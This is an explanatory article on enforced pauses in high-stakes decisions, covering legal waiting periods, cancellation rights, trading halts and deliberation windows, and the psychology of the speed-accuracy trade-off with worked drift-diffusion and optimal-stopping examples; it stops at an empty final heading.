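# Deliberation time and enforced pauses in high-stakes decisions

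## What an enforced pause is and what it is meant to improve

An enforced pause is a delay that a rule or a machine imposes and that the decision maker cannot skip. Governments make people wait before buying a gun and in cases of abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption (Grossmann, 2025, *Paternalism and Deliberation*). Stock exchanges stop trading when prices move sharply, and engineers can build a delay into software that acts on its own. All of these pauses rest on the belief that people choose better when they have time to think. Psychologists can measure a narrower version of this idea, the speed-accuracy trade-off, in which the same person makes more errors on the same task when deciding faster.

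High-stakes decisions do not always come with a pause. A firearms seller in Colorado must wait at least three days after starting the buyer's background check before handing over a gun, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Waiting Period To Deliver A Firearm* (2023). CBS News' *Want to buy a gun in Colorado?* describes the wait as cooling-off time, especially for buyers who might use the gun on themselves. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, asked its user to approve its commands by default until August 2026, when an automated check took over on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Mistakes can be irreversible in both settings, but a Claude Code user could approve a command with one click and no delay, whether it listed the files in a folder or deleted them.

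Whoever writes such a rule has to work out when the benefits of a forced delay outweigh the burden. Grossmann points out that the burden falls on everyone, however much thought they have already given the matter, so a buyer who has considered the purchase for a year waits as long as one who had the idea this morning. Waiting can also make the decision worse. *Timing decisions as the next frontier for collective intelligence* (2023) deals with choices about when to act, where gathering information uses up the time left to act. More time helps at first but hurts later, because the best moment has probably passed.

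### Four forms of pause

A *waiting period* is an enforced pause before a decision can take effect. For example, a couple who file for divorce may have to wait some months before the court issues the decree. The law delays the divorce but leaves the choice to the couple.

A *cancellation right* gives a buyer time to reconsider after signing. Somebody who signs for a water filter at the front door, for example, may withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. A buyer who does nothing keeps the filter and owes the money, whereas a gun buyer who never returns to the shop gets no gun. The filter buyer doesn't have to pause, since only the seller has to leave the matter open. Mankowski (2012), in *Right of Withdrawal*, describes European legal systems in which the contract binds provisionally from the start and others in which it has no force until the period ends, which brings the cancellation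 right close to a waiting period. Mankowski prefers the second approach for doorstep sales, because a seller could otherwise demand payment while the buyer is still reconsidering.

A *trading halt* is a temporary stop to trading, usually after a large price move. A saver who wants to sell a plunging share at once, for example, may find that the exchange has stopped trading in it for some minutes. The price move triggers the halt regardless of what any one person has decided, and the halt delays calm and frightened investors alike.

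The last form, the *deliberation window*, is a set time between an automated system's proposal to act and the act itself, during which somebody can check the proposal or stop it. A familiar example is a laptop that restarts after a ten-minute warning unless the owner postpones it. If the owner is out of the room, the laptop restarts. By contrast, when a bank's software holds a suspicious payment until a clerk releases it, the payment stays on hold if no clerk acts. The *default on expiry* is what happens if nobody has decided when the time runs out. A designer has to choose both this default and the length of the window.

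### What can happen during the delay

A pause can affect a decision through at least four different processes, each of which would produce a different pattern in the data. Defenders of pauses often speak as if time alone improved the decision.

During a pause, the person may weigh more evidence, as when a juror goes back over the testimony. If so, errors should fall as the pause gets longer, quickly at first and later hardly at all. The pause should also correct decisions in both directions, with some people dropping a purchase they were about to make and others making one they were about to refuse. It should do little when there is nothing to examine or when people finished thinking long before it began.

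A strong emotion or urge may fade during the pause. This takes hours but no thought, so it could happen while the person sleeps. If a pause works this way, people should mostly change their minds away from whatever the anger or the sales talk was pushing them towards, and these changes should be concentrated among people who were agitated when they chose. How long the pause needs to be depends on how long the feeling lasts; ten seconds will do little about a rage that takes an evening to subside. An evaluator also has to count what happens after the delay ends. If as many acts occur on the fourth day as would otherwise have occurred on the first, the pause has only postponed them.

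A pause may allow time for new information or a second person to arrive. In Mankowski's account of the cancellation right, a customer who ordered from a distance can examine the goods, a borrower can compare the loan with the rest of the market, and someone who signed at the door can think without the seller in the room. Under the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024), the three-day wait for a gun is extended if the records checks take longer, so the same delay lets the buyer cool off and the records arrive. If a pause helps by bringing in information or another person, decisions should change abruptly when the parcel, test result or colleague arrives, and extra days after that should add no benefit.

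The pause may instead deter people simply because it is inconvenient. A second trip to the shop or the clinic costs a day's wages and perhaps a night in a hotel, and some people will not bother. They drop out before the waiting period starts, so fewer people apply, and most who do apply go through with it. Whether people drop out depends on how hard the trip is for them, which has little to do with how shaky their reasons were, so the decline should be steepest among those who live far away or cannot take time off. A wait of the same length that required no second trip should have almost no effect. Some legislators may want fewer guns or fewer divorces, but a fee would also serve that aim, and the case for it has nothing to do with deliberation.

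Real pauses mix these processes. According to Mankowski, European lawmakers gave consumers the same right of withdrawal to protect them from being surprised by a seller at the door, from the risk of buying goods unseen, and from credit and timeshare contracts too long and complicated to understand. Consumers can use the right without showing that any of these dangers was present. Mankowski adds that the right's existence disciplines honest traders, though it does not deter fraudulent ones. If so, some buyers who never think of cancelling also benefit, because sellers pressure them less. An evaluator who compares only the totals before and after a new rule cannot tell which process produced the change, or therefore which part of the rule to keep.

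### What counts as a better decision

The clearest way to judge a decision is to compare it with a known right answer, such as which of two lines on a screen is longer or whether a patient had a fracture. Matters of taste have no such answer, so researchers have had to construct one. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, count a choice between two items as correct when people pick the one they rated higher beforehand. Where no ratings exist, they would use the item that the person chooses more often. Both methods measure consistency, so a person who consistently wants the wrong thing will still score very well.

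A second measure is whether people later regret or reverse their decisions, and outside the laboratory it is often the only practical one. In figures now more than a decade old, Mankowski put withdrawals at under 5 per cent of contracts, except in distance selling, where they allegedly reached 20 to 30 per cent in some areas. Such rates are hard to interpret, because a low rate could equally mean that buyers were content, forgot the deadline or were put off by the paperwork. Regret also misses some bad outcomes, since someone who gave up a good plan during the wait may never learn what it would have brought.

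A pause can also be judged by outcomes such as deaths, injuries or money lost, which are what most people ultimately care about. These outcomes are rare and slow to appear, and they depend on luck as well as on the quality of the decision. Evaluators therefore need many cases and a comparison group, and they have to count the harm the pause does to people who immediately needed what it delayed.

A change in behaviour is easier to record than any of these, but it does not by itself show an improvement. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, mention evidence that a cooling-off period between filing and decree lowers the divorce rate. The couples who stayed married may have reconciled, or they may have given up on the procedure and stayed unhappy. The divorce rate alone cannot distinguish these outcomes.

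In Grossmann's experiment, a player faces 25 boxes worth $20 each and may open any number of them, but one box, chosen at random, wipes out all the winnings if it is opened. Opening *k* boxes pays, on average, 20*k* × (25 − *k*)/25 dollars. Twelve boxes pay about $125 on average with a 48 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, while six pay about $91 with a 24 per cent chance. If a day's wait moves a player from twelve boxes to six, whether the decision improved depends on how much that player minds losing, which the number of boxes opened does not measure.

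The main subjects in Grossmann's experiment were members of the general population who made rules for the players and could cap the number of boxes. Some were told that the player would decide immediately, others that the player would decide a day later, and others that the player could revise the first choice the next day. The second condition resembles a waiting period and the third a cancellation right. The rule-makers expected a day's delay to make the average player more cautious and bring the player's choice closer to their own ideal, but they set the same cap with or without it. Those who could impose the delay themselves added it without relaxing the cap. Only four people played, so the experiment provides no evidence that waiting makes anyone more careful. But it suggests that a rule-maker may judge a pause by whether other people end up choosing what the rule-maker would have chosen.

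### Chosen time and assigned time

Much of the data on decision time comes from people who took as long as they liked, so it cannot show how a pause would affect them. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann call decision time endogenous when people choose it and exogenous when an experimenter imposes it. They say that most experiments of the exogenous kind set a maximum time, and only some set a minimum. An enforced pause is a minimum, so most of the experimental evidence bears on it only indirectly.

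The drift-diffusion model shows most clearly why the two kinds of data differ. In this model, noisy evidence adds up over time until it reaches a threshold that triggers the choice. The evidence drifts towards the better option at rate δ, with noise of size α. If an experimenter stops the person at a fixed time *s*, the chance that the evidence so far points the right way is Φ(δ√*s*/α), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ/α at 0.5 and time in seconds, accuracy rises with the assigned time, from 69 per cent after one second to 84 per cent after four and 98 per cent after sixteen. When people choose when to stop, those who happen to receive clear evidence stop early and are usually right. Clear evidence is more common with easy questions, so late answers come disproportionately from hard questions and muddled evidence. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when a person does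 not know beforehand how far apart the options are, but has correct expectations about how far apart they tend to be, these two kinds of selection together always outweigh the gain from extra information, so slower answers are worse on average even though being made to wait would have left the same person better informed.

Both patterns occur in practice. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015), an earlier version of the same work, cites experiments in which slow answers were less accurate than fast ones under ordinary conditions but more accurate when the experimenters rewarded speed. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports that the chess moves players choose to think about longest tend to be worse, but that among moves that took equally long, those made with more time left on the clock were better.

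Decision speed depends on the person as well as the question. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, participants with higher intelligence scores were faster only on simple tests, and took longer to reach the correct solution on hard ones. Comparing slow deciders with fast ones can therefore make slowness look beneficial when it is partly a sign of ability, while comparing slow answers with fast ones can make it look harmful. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, reanalysed two sets of choice data and found that neither type of choice was systematically faster once they allowed for how strongly people preferred one option. A quick decision may only mean that the choice was easy, which makes it hard to design a pause that slows down only hasty people.

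Random assignment solves this only if the analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined results from 21 laboratories and 3,596 participants to test whether people share more money with a group when they must decide within ten seconds than when they must wait at least ten. With everyone included, the hurried group gave 0.37 percentage points less, effectively no difference. But 65.9 per cent of the hurried group missed the deadline, and 7.5 per cent of the other group answered too soon. When the researchers excluded these people, the hurried group appeared to give 10.37 points more. Those excluded were mostly slow responders from the hurried group, and earlier studies had found slow responders less generous, so the exclusions could produce a gap even if time pressure had no effect. Because so many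 people answered late, the full comparison cannot rule out that a deadline everyone met would have made a difference.

A pause that nobody can skip avoids the problem of missed deadlines, but an evaluator who looks only at people who completed the wait introduces the same selection bias. The buyers who come back on the third day are those who still want to buy. A fair comparison has to start with everyone who asked to buy and, if the wait discourages people from asking, everyone who might have asked without it.

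## Measuring how accuracy changes with decision time

Laboratory experimenters can avoid this selection problem by setting the decision time themselves and testing the same person hundreds of times at each setting. Psychologists took a long time to do this. Woodworth showed in 1899 that hand movements become less accurate as they speed up, but this work did not test decisions. Henmon (1911) asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted their answers by how long each had taken, and found that accuracy varied with time in an orderly way. His subjects chose their own pace, however, so his results have the same selection problem. Garrett named the relation in 1922, and few people studied it for the next three decades.

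Interest in the trade-off between speed and accuracy revived through statistics. In the 1940s Abraham Wald showed that an inspector checking whether a batch has too many defects can examine fewer items on average by taking them one at a time and stopping once the evidence is strong enough than by using a sample of fixed size. Stone (1960) applied the same idea to human choice. Howell and Kreidler (1963) ran the first experiment that deliberately varied how people traded speed against accuracy, telling different groups to be fast, accurate or both. Wickelgren (1977) argued for measuring the whole curve of accuracy against time, because a single average time and error rate may show only how cautious people were.

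### Ways of changing how long people take

The most common method is still to tell people to hurry or to take care. It needs little training and has large effects. But people may interpret "as fast as possible" differently, they tend to slip back towards their usual pace, and hardly any can keep more than about three settings apart. Fitts (1966) instead gave people a point for a fast correct answer and took one away for a slow wrong answer. He encouraged care by raising the penalty for fast errors, and speed by raising the penalty for slow correct answers. People need practice to learn how to score well under such a scheme.

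A simpler method is to set a deadline and use a tone or message to signal each late answer. Three deadlines are enough to describe the curve mathematically, and five to eight are common. People guess when the deadline is too short, and a deadline that is too long has no effect. Instructions, points and deadlines all work by changing how cautious people try to be, so they measure what people do when they know they must hurry.

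A response signal controls decision time directly. The person sees the item, waits for a tone, and then answers within a short window, usually 300 milliseconds or less. According to *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, experimenters typically discard answers outside that window. This creates a smaller version of the exclusion problem that Bouwmeester and colleagues ran into. If the delay before the tone varies unpredictably from trial to trial, people cannot adjust their caution to it beforehand. The response signal is the closest laboratory method to an enforced pause because it sets a minimum time as well as a maximum. Its weakness is that when the delay is long, the person may have decided well before the tone. Meyer and colleagues (1988) therefore let people answer whenever they were ready and interrupted only some of the trials with a signal.

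The choice of method seems to matter less than one might expect. Dambacher and Hübner (2013) tested the same people on the same task with both deadlines and response signals. The two curves closely matched, though people did somewhat worse with signals, perhaps because they also had to watch for the cue.

Response signals also helped to settle a dispute by showing that extra time does more than reduce guessing. Ollman (1966) had proposed that people either guess at once or think the problem through, so slowing down only makes them guess less often. If so, a pause just long enough to prevent a blind guess would give the full benefit. Swensson (1972) found that this fitted easy comparisons, but on harder ones accuracy kept changing with time even after he removed the likely guesses. Reed (1973) prevented early guesses by letting people answer only at a signal, and accuracy still rose with time.

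### The response-signal curve

In these experiments accuracy usually stays at chance for a moment, climbs steeply and then levels off. An equation that researchers credit to Wickelgren describes this shape:

accuracy = *L*(1 − exp(−*b*(*t* − *d*))) for *t* greater than *d*, and zero before that.

Accuracy here is usually measured as d-prime, a score that is zero for someone who is guessing and rises as they get better at telling the two kinds of item apart. *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* (Baek and Park, 2023) uses the same curve for the proportion of correct answers by adding 0.5, the proportion expected from guessing between two options.

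The dead time *d* is how long it takes before the person can do better than guess. The ceiling *L* is the level that accuracy approaches when the person has as much time as they like. The rate *b* determines how quickly accuracy climbs from chance towards *L* after the dead time. Accuracy has covered about 63 per cent of that distance at time *d* + 1/*b* and about 95 per cent at *d* + 3/*b*.

Suppose somebody has a dead time of 0.3 seconds, a rate of 5 per second and a ceiling of 90 per cent correct. They score 50 per cent at 0.3 seconds, 75 per cent at 0.5 seconds and 89 per cent at one second. Between two and ten seconds, they gain less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

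More time cannot raise accuracy above the ceiling. If the picture is too blurred, or the person does not know what to look for, looking longer will not make them more accurate. Raising the ceiling requires a sharper picture or a better-informed colleague. A pause that ends before the dead time is over does not improve accuracy either.

People can differ in one of the curve's three parts without differing in the others. Heitz and Engle (2007) compared people with high and low working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Participants identified the middle letter in a row of distracting letters, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the harder rows, both groups began near chance and appeared to reach the same ceiling, but accuracy rose faster in the high group. More time would close that kind of gap, but not a difference in ceilings.

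Measuring these curves takes a lot of data. Baek and Park say it typically requires six to eight delays with 100 trials each, although they obtained similar curves from an eighth of the usual trials by choosing each delay according to how much it would add to the estimate. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* describes another way to reduce the number of trials, by having participants judge whether a word had occurred in a sentence at each of 18 tones, 250 milliseconds apart. Evaluators of a real waiting period, such as one before a divorce, cannot have the same people repeat the decision hundreds of times, so they have to compare different people, usually at only one or two lengths of delay.

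### The drift-diffusion model

The response-signal curve describes how accuracy grows with decision time. The drift-diffusion model also explains why accuracy grows and when a person would choose to stop. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) set out the model's simplest version in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*.

Let *x* be the running balance of evidence between two answers, starting at zero, and count evidence for the correct answer as positive. In each short interval d*t*, the balance changes by *a* d*t*, where *a* is the drift, plus random noise with variance *c*² d*t*. After time *t*, the balance has a mean of *at* and a standard deviation of *c*√*t*. More time improves accuracy because the mean grows in proportion to *t*, while the standard deviation grows only with √*t*. A person who must answer at an assigned time *t* is correct with probability Φ(*a*√*t*/*c*). Fudenberg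 and colleagues write the same formula as Φ(δ√*s*/α).

A person who is free to choose when to answer stops as soon as the balance reaches +*z* or −*z*, where *z* is the decision threshold. If the two answers were equally likely at the outset, evidence of size *z* makes the favoured answer exp(2*az*/*c*²) times as likely as the other. The chance of having stopped at the wrong one is therefore

error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2*az*/*c*²)).

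The average time follows from the average distance covered. The balance finishes at +*z* when the person is right and at −*z* when they are wrong, so its average finishing point is *z*(1 − 2 × error rate), which equals *z* tanh(*az*/*c*²). It gets there at an average speed of *a*, which gives

mean decision time = (*z*/*a*) tanh(*az*/*c*²).

The function tanh starts at zero and levels off at 1, so for a cautious person the mean time is close to *z*/*a*. With *a* and *c* both set to 1, and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these values:

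| Threshold | Errors when free to stop | Mean decision time | Errors if made to answer at exactly that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 | 32% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.99 | 4.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowers the error rate by 15 percentage points and adds about half a unit of time. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds a whole unit of time and lowers the error rate by only about one and a half points, so the best place to stop depends on how harmful errors and delays are. The odds of being right improve more steadily. Each extra unit of threshold multiplies them by about seven and, at the higher thresholds, takes about one unit of time. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, reported the corresponding pattern in data from a wide variety of tasks, with the logarithm of the odds rising linearly with reaction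 time.

The last column of the table matters for designing a pause. A person made to answer at 1.93 time units makes more than four times as many errors as a person who decides when to stop and takes 1.93 units on average. The first person would need about 4.4 units to do as well. The person who decides when to stop saves time on clear cases and spends it on unclear ones. A minimum wait lets people take longer over unclear cases, but it also uses up time on cases that were already clear.

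In this simple version of the model, accuracy approaches 100% as the threshold rises. Ratcliff (1978) let the drift vary at random from trial to trial, as it would if attention wandered or some items were harder than they looked. On some trials the drift then points towards the wrong answer, and more time makes an error more likely. As the threshold rises, accuracy therefore levels off at the share of trials on which the drift points towards the right answer.

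### How well the model fits

Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, tested this fuller version with a display of dots, some of which moved together to the left or right while the rest jumped at random. Fifteen students pressed a key to show which way the dots were moving. As the chance that a dot moved in the shared direction rose from 5 to 50 per cent, accuracy rose from 58 to 94 per cent and the mean response time fell from about 660 to 550 milliseconds. The model reproduced accuracy and the whole spread of response times, for both right and wrong answers, with only the drift changing between levels of difficulty.

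In a second experiment, 14 students did some blocks of trials as fast as they could and others as accurately as they could. Aiming for accuracy added 120 to 200 milliseconds to the median response time and 250 to 550 milliseconds at the slow end of the range, but it raised accuracy by at most six percentage points, and in some cases not at all. Setting the model's two thresholds about 40 per cent further apart was enough to fit these results.

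The fitted values suggest why extra time improved accuracy so little on the hardest displays. In the first experiment, the drift on those displays averaged 0.042, with a standard deviation of 0.122 from trial to trial. If those figures are right, the drift was towards the wrong answer on more than a third of trials, and unlimited time would have raised accuracy from 58 per cent to only about 63. The second experiment's values imply a limit of about 66 per cent. Both limits are rough because trial-to-trial variation is among the quantities that the model estimates least reliably.

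The model can also separate caution from ability. Older adults are slower than students at many two-choice tasks. Ratcliff and McKoon's review of six experiments attributes almost all of the difference to wider thresholds, whereas psychologists used to assume that all of older adults' mental processes had slowed. In most of the tasks, the older adults' evidence was not significantly worse than the students'. A compulsory delay would probably add less for people who, like these older adults, already take more care than others.

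The most informative experiment for enforced pauses is Ratcliff (2006), in which the same people sometimes answered freely and sometimes waited for a signal. A version of the model in which evidence kept accumulating until the signal did not fit both sets of data. The versions that did fit assumed that people settle on an answer when they reach their usual threshold, then hold it until they may respond. If so, waiting improves only decisions that are still unfinished. Someone with a threshold of 1 in the table would make about 12 per cent errors whether they had to wait 10 units or 100. A longer wait would help them only if it also led them to demand more evidence or reconsider an answer they had settled on.

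Most tests of the model compared two settings, fast and careful. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (Rafiei and Rahnev, 2021) used five, from time pressure so severe that people were nearly guessing to no pressure, and combined them with five levels of difficulty. Twenty people each judged the tilt of a faint striped patch 5,000 times. The main analysis left out five of them who could not answer quickly enough in the most hurried condition, but including them gave very similar results.

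Rafiei and Rahnev used two widely used software packages to fit the standard model, in which time pressure changes only the threshold and difficulty changes only the drift. Neither fit reproduced any of three patterns in the data. First, wrong answers came about 13 milliseconds sooner than right ones under extreme time pressure, 38 milliseconds sooner under strong pressure, and 51 milliseconds later with no pressure. The other two patterns were in the spread of response times relative to their mean and in the skewness, which measures how far the distribution stretches towards slow answers. Both fell and then rose as the pressure eased. They roughly reproduced the first pattern by letting evidence start beyond the threshold, which would mean that the person had decided before seeing anything.

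When Rafiei and Rahnev fitted every condition separately, time pressure affected the drift slightly more than the threshold. Taken literally, this means hurried people get worse evidence as well as settling for less of it, so relieving the pressure could help more than the standard model predicts. Rafiei and Rahnev are wary of that reading because nearly every quantity in the model shifted with both pressure and difficulty, and they doubt that each one corresponds to a separate psychological process. There are also reasons not to reject the model. Two of the three curves get their shape from the most extreme condition, and the patch appeared for only 33 milliseconds, which may not suit a model in which evidence keeps arriving. The trade-off itself was clear, as accuracy rose steadily with response time across the five settings.

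### How far these tasks are from real decisions

Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the model only for choices made in a single step and in less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. A judge passing sentence or a surgeon considering an operation works through many steps and may learn only years later, or never, whether the decision was right. A ten-minute consultation lasts about 900 times as long as the average response to the hardest dots, and Colorado's three-day wait for a gun lasts nearly 400,000 times as long. The data do not justify extending the curves that far, so they cannot show whether a three-day wait is better than a two-day wait.

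Duggins and Eliasmith (2024), in *A Spiking Neural Model of Decision Making and the Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off*, point out that perceptual tasks rarely call for conscious deliberation, extended assessment of risk or a voluntary search for more information. They also analysed a slower task, in which 55 people saw a new piece of evidence about one of two stocks every half-second and stopped when they were ready to pick the better one. People who looked at more evidence chose more accurately, so the trade-off extends beyond quick perceptual judgements. But the drift-diffusion model did poorly on this task, and often predicted accuracy wrongly when fitted only to how long people took. The evidence also arrived on a fixed schedule, whereas judges and surgeons have to work out what evidence to look for. Neither the response-signal curve nor the drift-diffusion formulas cover that part of the decision.

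## Working out how much time a decision deserves

The theory behind the laboratory curves shows what the right amount of time depends on. It starts with the sequential probability ratio test, an inspection procedure that Wald devised in the 1940s.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and somebody has to find out which by tossing it. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 per cent coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The tester keeps a running product of these factors, called the likelihood ratio, and stops when it reaches an upper or lower limit chosen in advance. If the limits correspond to a lead of eight for either heads or tails, the odds at stopping are about 26 to 1, so the tester is wrong about 4 per cent of the time. This takes 37 tosses on average. A tester who fixed the number of tosses beforehand and went with the majority would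 need about 75 to be equally accurate.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. Bogacz and colleagues show that as observations become smaller and more frequent, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio becomes the running balance of evidence in the drift-diffusion model. A person with a fixed decision threshold therefore reaches a given accuracy in the least average time. The guarantee covers only the average, so an unlucky tester may still be tossing the coin after 75 throws. It also assumes that the tester knows what the two possibilities are and that each toss is as informative as the last. It doesn't specify how accurate the tester should try to be.

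### Decisions that repeat

For someone who makes the same kind of decision over and over and earns a fixed amount for each right answer, there is a natural way to choose. The person should maximise the reward rate, which is the share of right answers divided by the average time from one decision to the next:

reward rate = (1 − error rate)/(mean decision time + *D*).

Here *D* is the time in each round not spent deciding, such as pressing the key and waiting for the next question. With the drift *a* and the noise *c* set to 1, as in the earlier table, the best threshold *z* satisfies exp(2*z*) − 1 = 2(*D* − *z*). If *D* is 1, the person should spend only 0.15 units deciding and get 31 per cent of answers wrong. If *D* is 10, they should spend 1.3 units and get 5 per cent wrong. A mistake wastes the whole round, so longer rounds justify more care. If *D* were 0, the best strategy would be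 to guess.

Bogacz and colleagues also found that a delay after errors alone has the same effect on the best threshold as an equal delay after every answer. An enforced gap between decisions can therefore make it more worthwhile to decide carefully, even if nobody can use the gap to think.

The best combinations of speed and accuracy fall on a single curve, whatever the difficulty of the task. At the curve's peak, where people get about 17 per cent of answers wrong, the best decision time is only about 19 per cent of *D*. The best time is shorter for easier questions because they need less thought, and for harder ones because extra time helps less.

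Most people take longer than this. *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents* (Holmes and Cohen, 2014) reviews two experiments in which 80 people judged moving dots or patterns of stars and tried to earn as much as they could in blocks of a few minutes. The 30 per cent who earned most were close to the curve. The majority were slower and more accurate than would have earned them the most.

Practice narrows the gap. In *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, Balci, Simen and colleagues (2011) trained 17 people for at least 13 sessions on a dot task with five levels of difficulty. Their average performance moved towards the curve, though they remained too slow on the two hardest levels, one of which contained no information. Early on, they seemed to value accuracy for its own sake. Later, those who were worse at judging time intervals stayed further from the best threshold. By the end, a single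 threshold for all five levels fitted their behaviour well, and it earned them almost as much as adjusting to each level would have. Small departures from the best threshold generally reduce the reward only slightly. In an example from Holmes and Cohen, a threshold that is a quarter too high or too low loses only about 1 per cent of the reward.

*People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* (Taylor, Brown and Evans, 2025) found the same excess of caution in every group across three experiments, including one group told to ignore errors. All the groups moved closer to the best threshold over 20 blocks, but boredom or fatigue could also have made them less careful. The researchers excluded 91 of the 434 participants for scoring below 60 per cent, which may have removed some of the hastiest. However, *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*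 (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) found that people achieved nearly the best possible reward rate when they combined information from several senses.

Seemingly excessive caution may also bring later benefits. In the rat experiments in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, slow early decisions reduced the animals' reward at first but helped them learn faster, and could increase their total reward.

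A longer compulsory wait would further lower the reward rate of people who are already too slow. But in these experiments a mistake leads only to a missed payment and some lost time, whereas releasing a fraudulent payment or operating on the wrong knee can do much more harm.

### One decision with a large loss

For a single decision, the sensible aim is to minimise the expected cost:

(loss from an error × error rate) + (cost of time × mean decision time).

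Suppose the two answers are equally likely at the outset, both mistakes are equally costly, and *a*, *c* and the cost of each unit of time are all 1. The best threshold then satisfies loss = 2*z* + sinh(2*z*), where sinh(2*z*) is half the difference between exp(2*z*) and exp(−2*z*). Solving this for different losses gives:

| Loss from an error | Best threshold | Mean decision time | Error rate | Expected cost |
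|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 6.4% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.62 | 2.60 | 0.52% | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.80 | 3.79 | 0.05% | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.95 | 4.95 | 0.005% | 5.5 |

Raising the loss from 10 to 1,000 roughly triples the best deliberation time. Beyond that, each tenfold rise adds only about 1.15 units, because the odds of being right grow exponentially with the threshold. Very high stakes therefore justify more time, but the increase is far smaller than the increase in the loss.

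To use the table, a designer has to know how long one unit is. A unit is the time after which a person forced to answer would be right in 84 per cent of cases. Suppose a unit is ten minutes for a bank clerk checking a suspicious payment, and those ten minutes cost the bank £5 in wages. If a wrong decision costs £5,000, or 1,000 times the cost of a unit, the clerk should take 38 minutes on average. If a wrong decision costs £50, the clerk should take an average of 12 minutes.

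Few designers will know the loss precisely, and overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. If the true loss is 1,000, an estimate of 100 raises the expected cost from 4.3 to 7.8, while an estimate of 10,000 raises it only to 5.0.

All these figures are for someone who stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If a rule made everyone think for the same time before answering, the best time for a loss of 1,000 would be about 8.5 units, with an expected cost of 10.3. These two figures assume that people keep weighing evidence until the end, which Ratcliff's response-signal experiment gives reason to doubt.

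People can get close to the best threshold when the costs are explicit. Bogacz and colleagues cite an experiment by Busemeyer and Rapoport (1988) in which participants chose thresholds near those that minimised the expected cost.

### When waiting stops paying

The calculation depends on evidence continuing to arrive. If the drift is zero, the best threshold is also zero, however large the loss. A clerk who has read the whole file on a payment should telephone the customer instead of rereading it. When no new evidence is arriving, a larger loss makes it more valuable to find another source but does not justify a longer pause.

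Evidence can also go out of date. The running balance counts the first observation as heavily as the latest, which makes sense only if the facts have stayed the same. When they change, newer evidence deserves more weight, and a person who began early may have to discard some of what they learned. It is unclear how well people do this. *Of monkeys and men* (Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments in which late evidence had more influence than early evidence, and others in which some participants gave early evidence more weight.

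Waiting can do harm. The best threshold depends on the ratio of the loss to the harm done by each unit of delay. If a patient is bleeding and each unit of delay does 100 units of harm instead of 1, a loss of 1,000 justifies no more thought than a loss of 10 did before. The best deliberation time drops from 3.8 units to 1.2. If the harm per unit of delay starts small and grows, the threshold should start high and fall over time. Boehm and colleagues report that people who buy information piece by piece, at a rising price, lower their thresholds in roughly this way.

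### When the difficulty is unknown

So far the decision maker has known how far apart the two options are, but not which is better. If the evidence is still evenly balanced after a long look, this person should conclude that the noise has happened to cancel out and carry on as if starting afresh, which is why a fixed threshold is best.

Choosing between two flats is different, because the buyer does not know whether one is much better or they are nearly the same. If the evidence is still balanced after a long search, they are probably about equally good, and the buyer may as well pick either. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that in this situation the gap in estimated value that justifies stopping should shrink steadily towards zero as the search goes on. It shrinks because each new piece of evidence changes a well-informed opinion less than it changed the first impression, and because choosing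 the worse of two similar flats does little harm.

The late choices of even a perfect decision maker are therefore less accurate. For long decision times, Fudenberg and colleagues approximate the best threshold on the running balance as

1/(2*k*(1/σ² + *t*/α²)),

where *k* is the cost of a unit of time, σ is how widely the value of each option varies, and α is the noise in the evidence about it. Set σ and α to 1 and *k* to 0.05. Those who choose to stop after nine units are then right a little under 60 per cent of the time, and those who stop after 19 units about 53 per cent. Yet if everybody had to gather evidence for exactly nine units, about 90 per cent would choose correctly.

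Fudenberg and colleagues tested the model on data from 39 hungry people choosing between snacks. A falling threshold fitted significantly better than a constant one for all but three. The direct evidence was weaker, because only 12 people showed a significant difference in speed between right and wrong choices, though all 12 were faster when right. Boehm and colleagues are more sceptical about falling thresholds in general. In a survey of earlier experiments, they found falling thresholds mainly after long practice or where rewards came after a delay, and the gain over a fixed threshold may be small.

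The threshold should fall more slowly if hard cases matter as much as easy ones. A blurred X-ray may show a fracture just as serious as one on a sharp X-ray, so a doctor cannot assume that a close call is harmless. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss earlier work on this case, in which the stakes are known but the quality of the evidence is not. The best threshold still falls, because a long and inconclusive look suggests that more looking will not help.

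They also prove that almost any pattern of stopping is optimal under some assumption about how harmful delay is. Someone who dithers for an hour and someone who decides in a minute may both be acting sensibly if delay harms them to different degrees, so we cannot tell from their timing alone that either needs a pause.

### Waiting before an irreversible act

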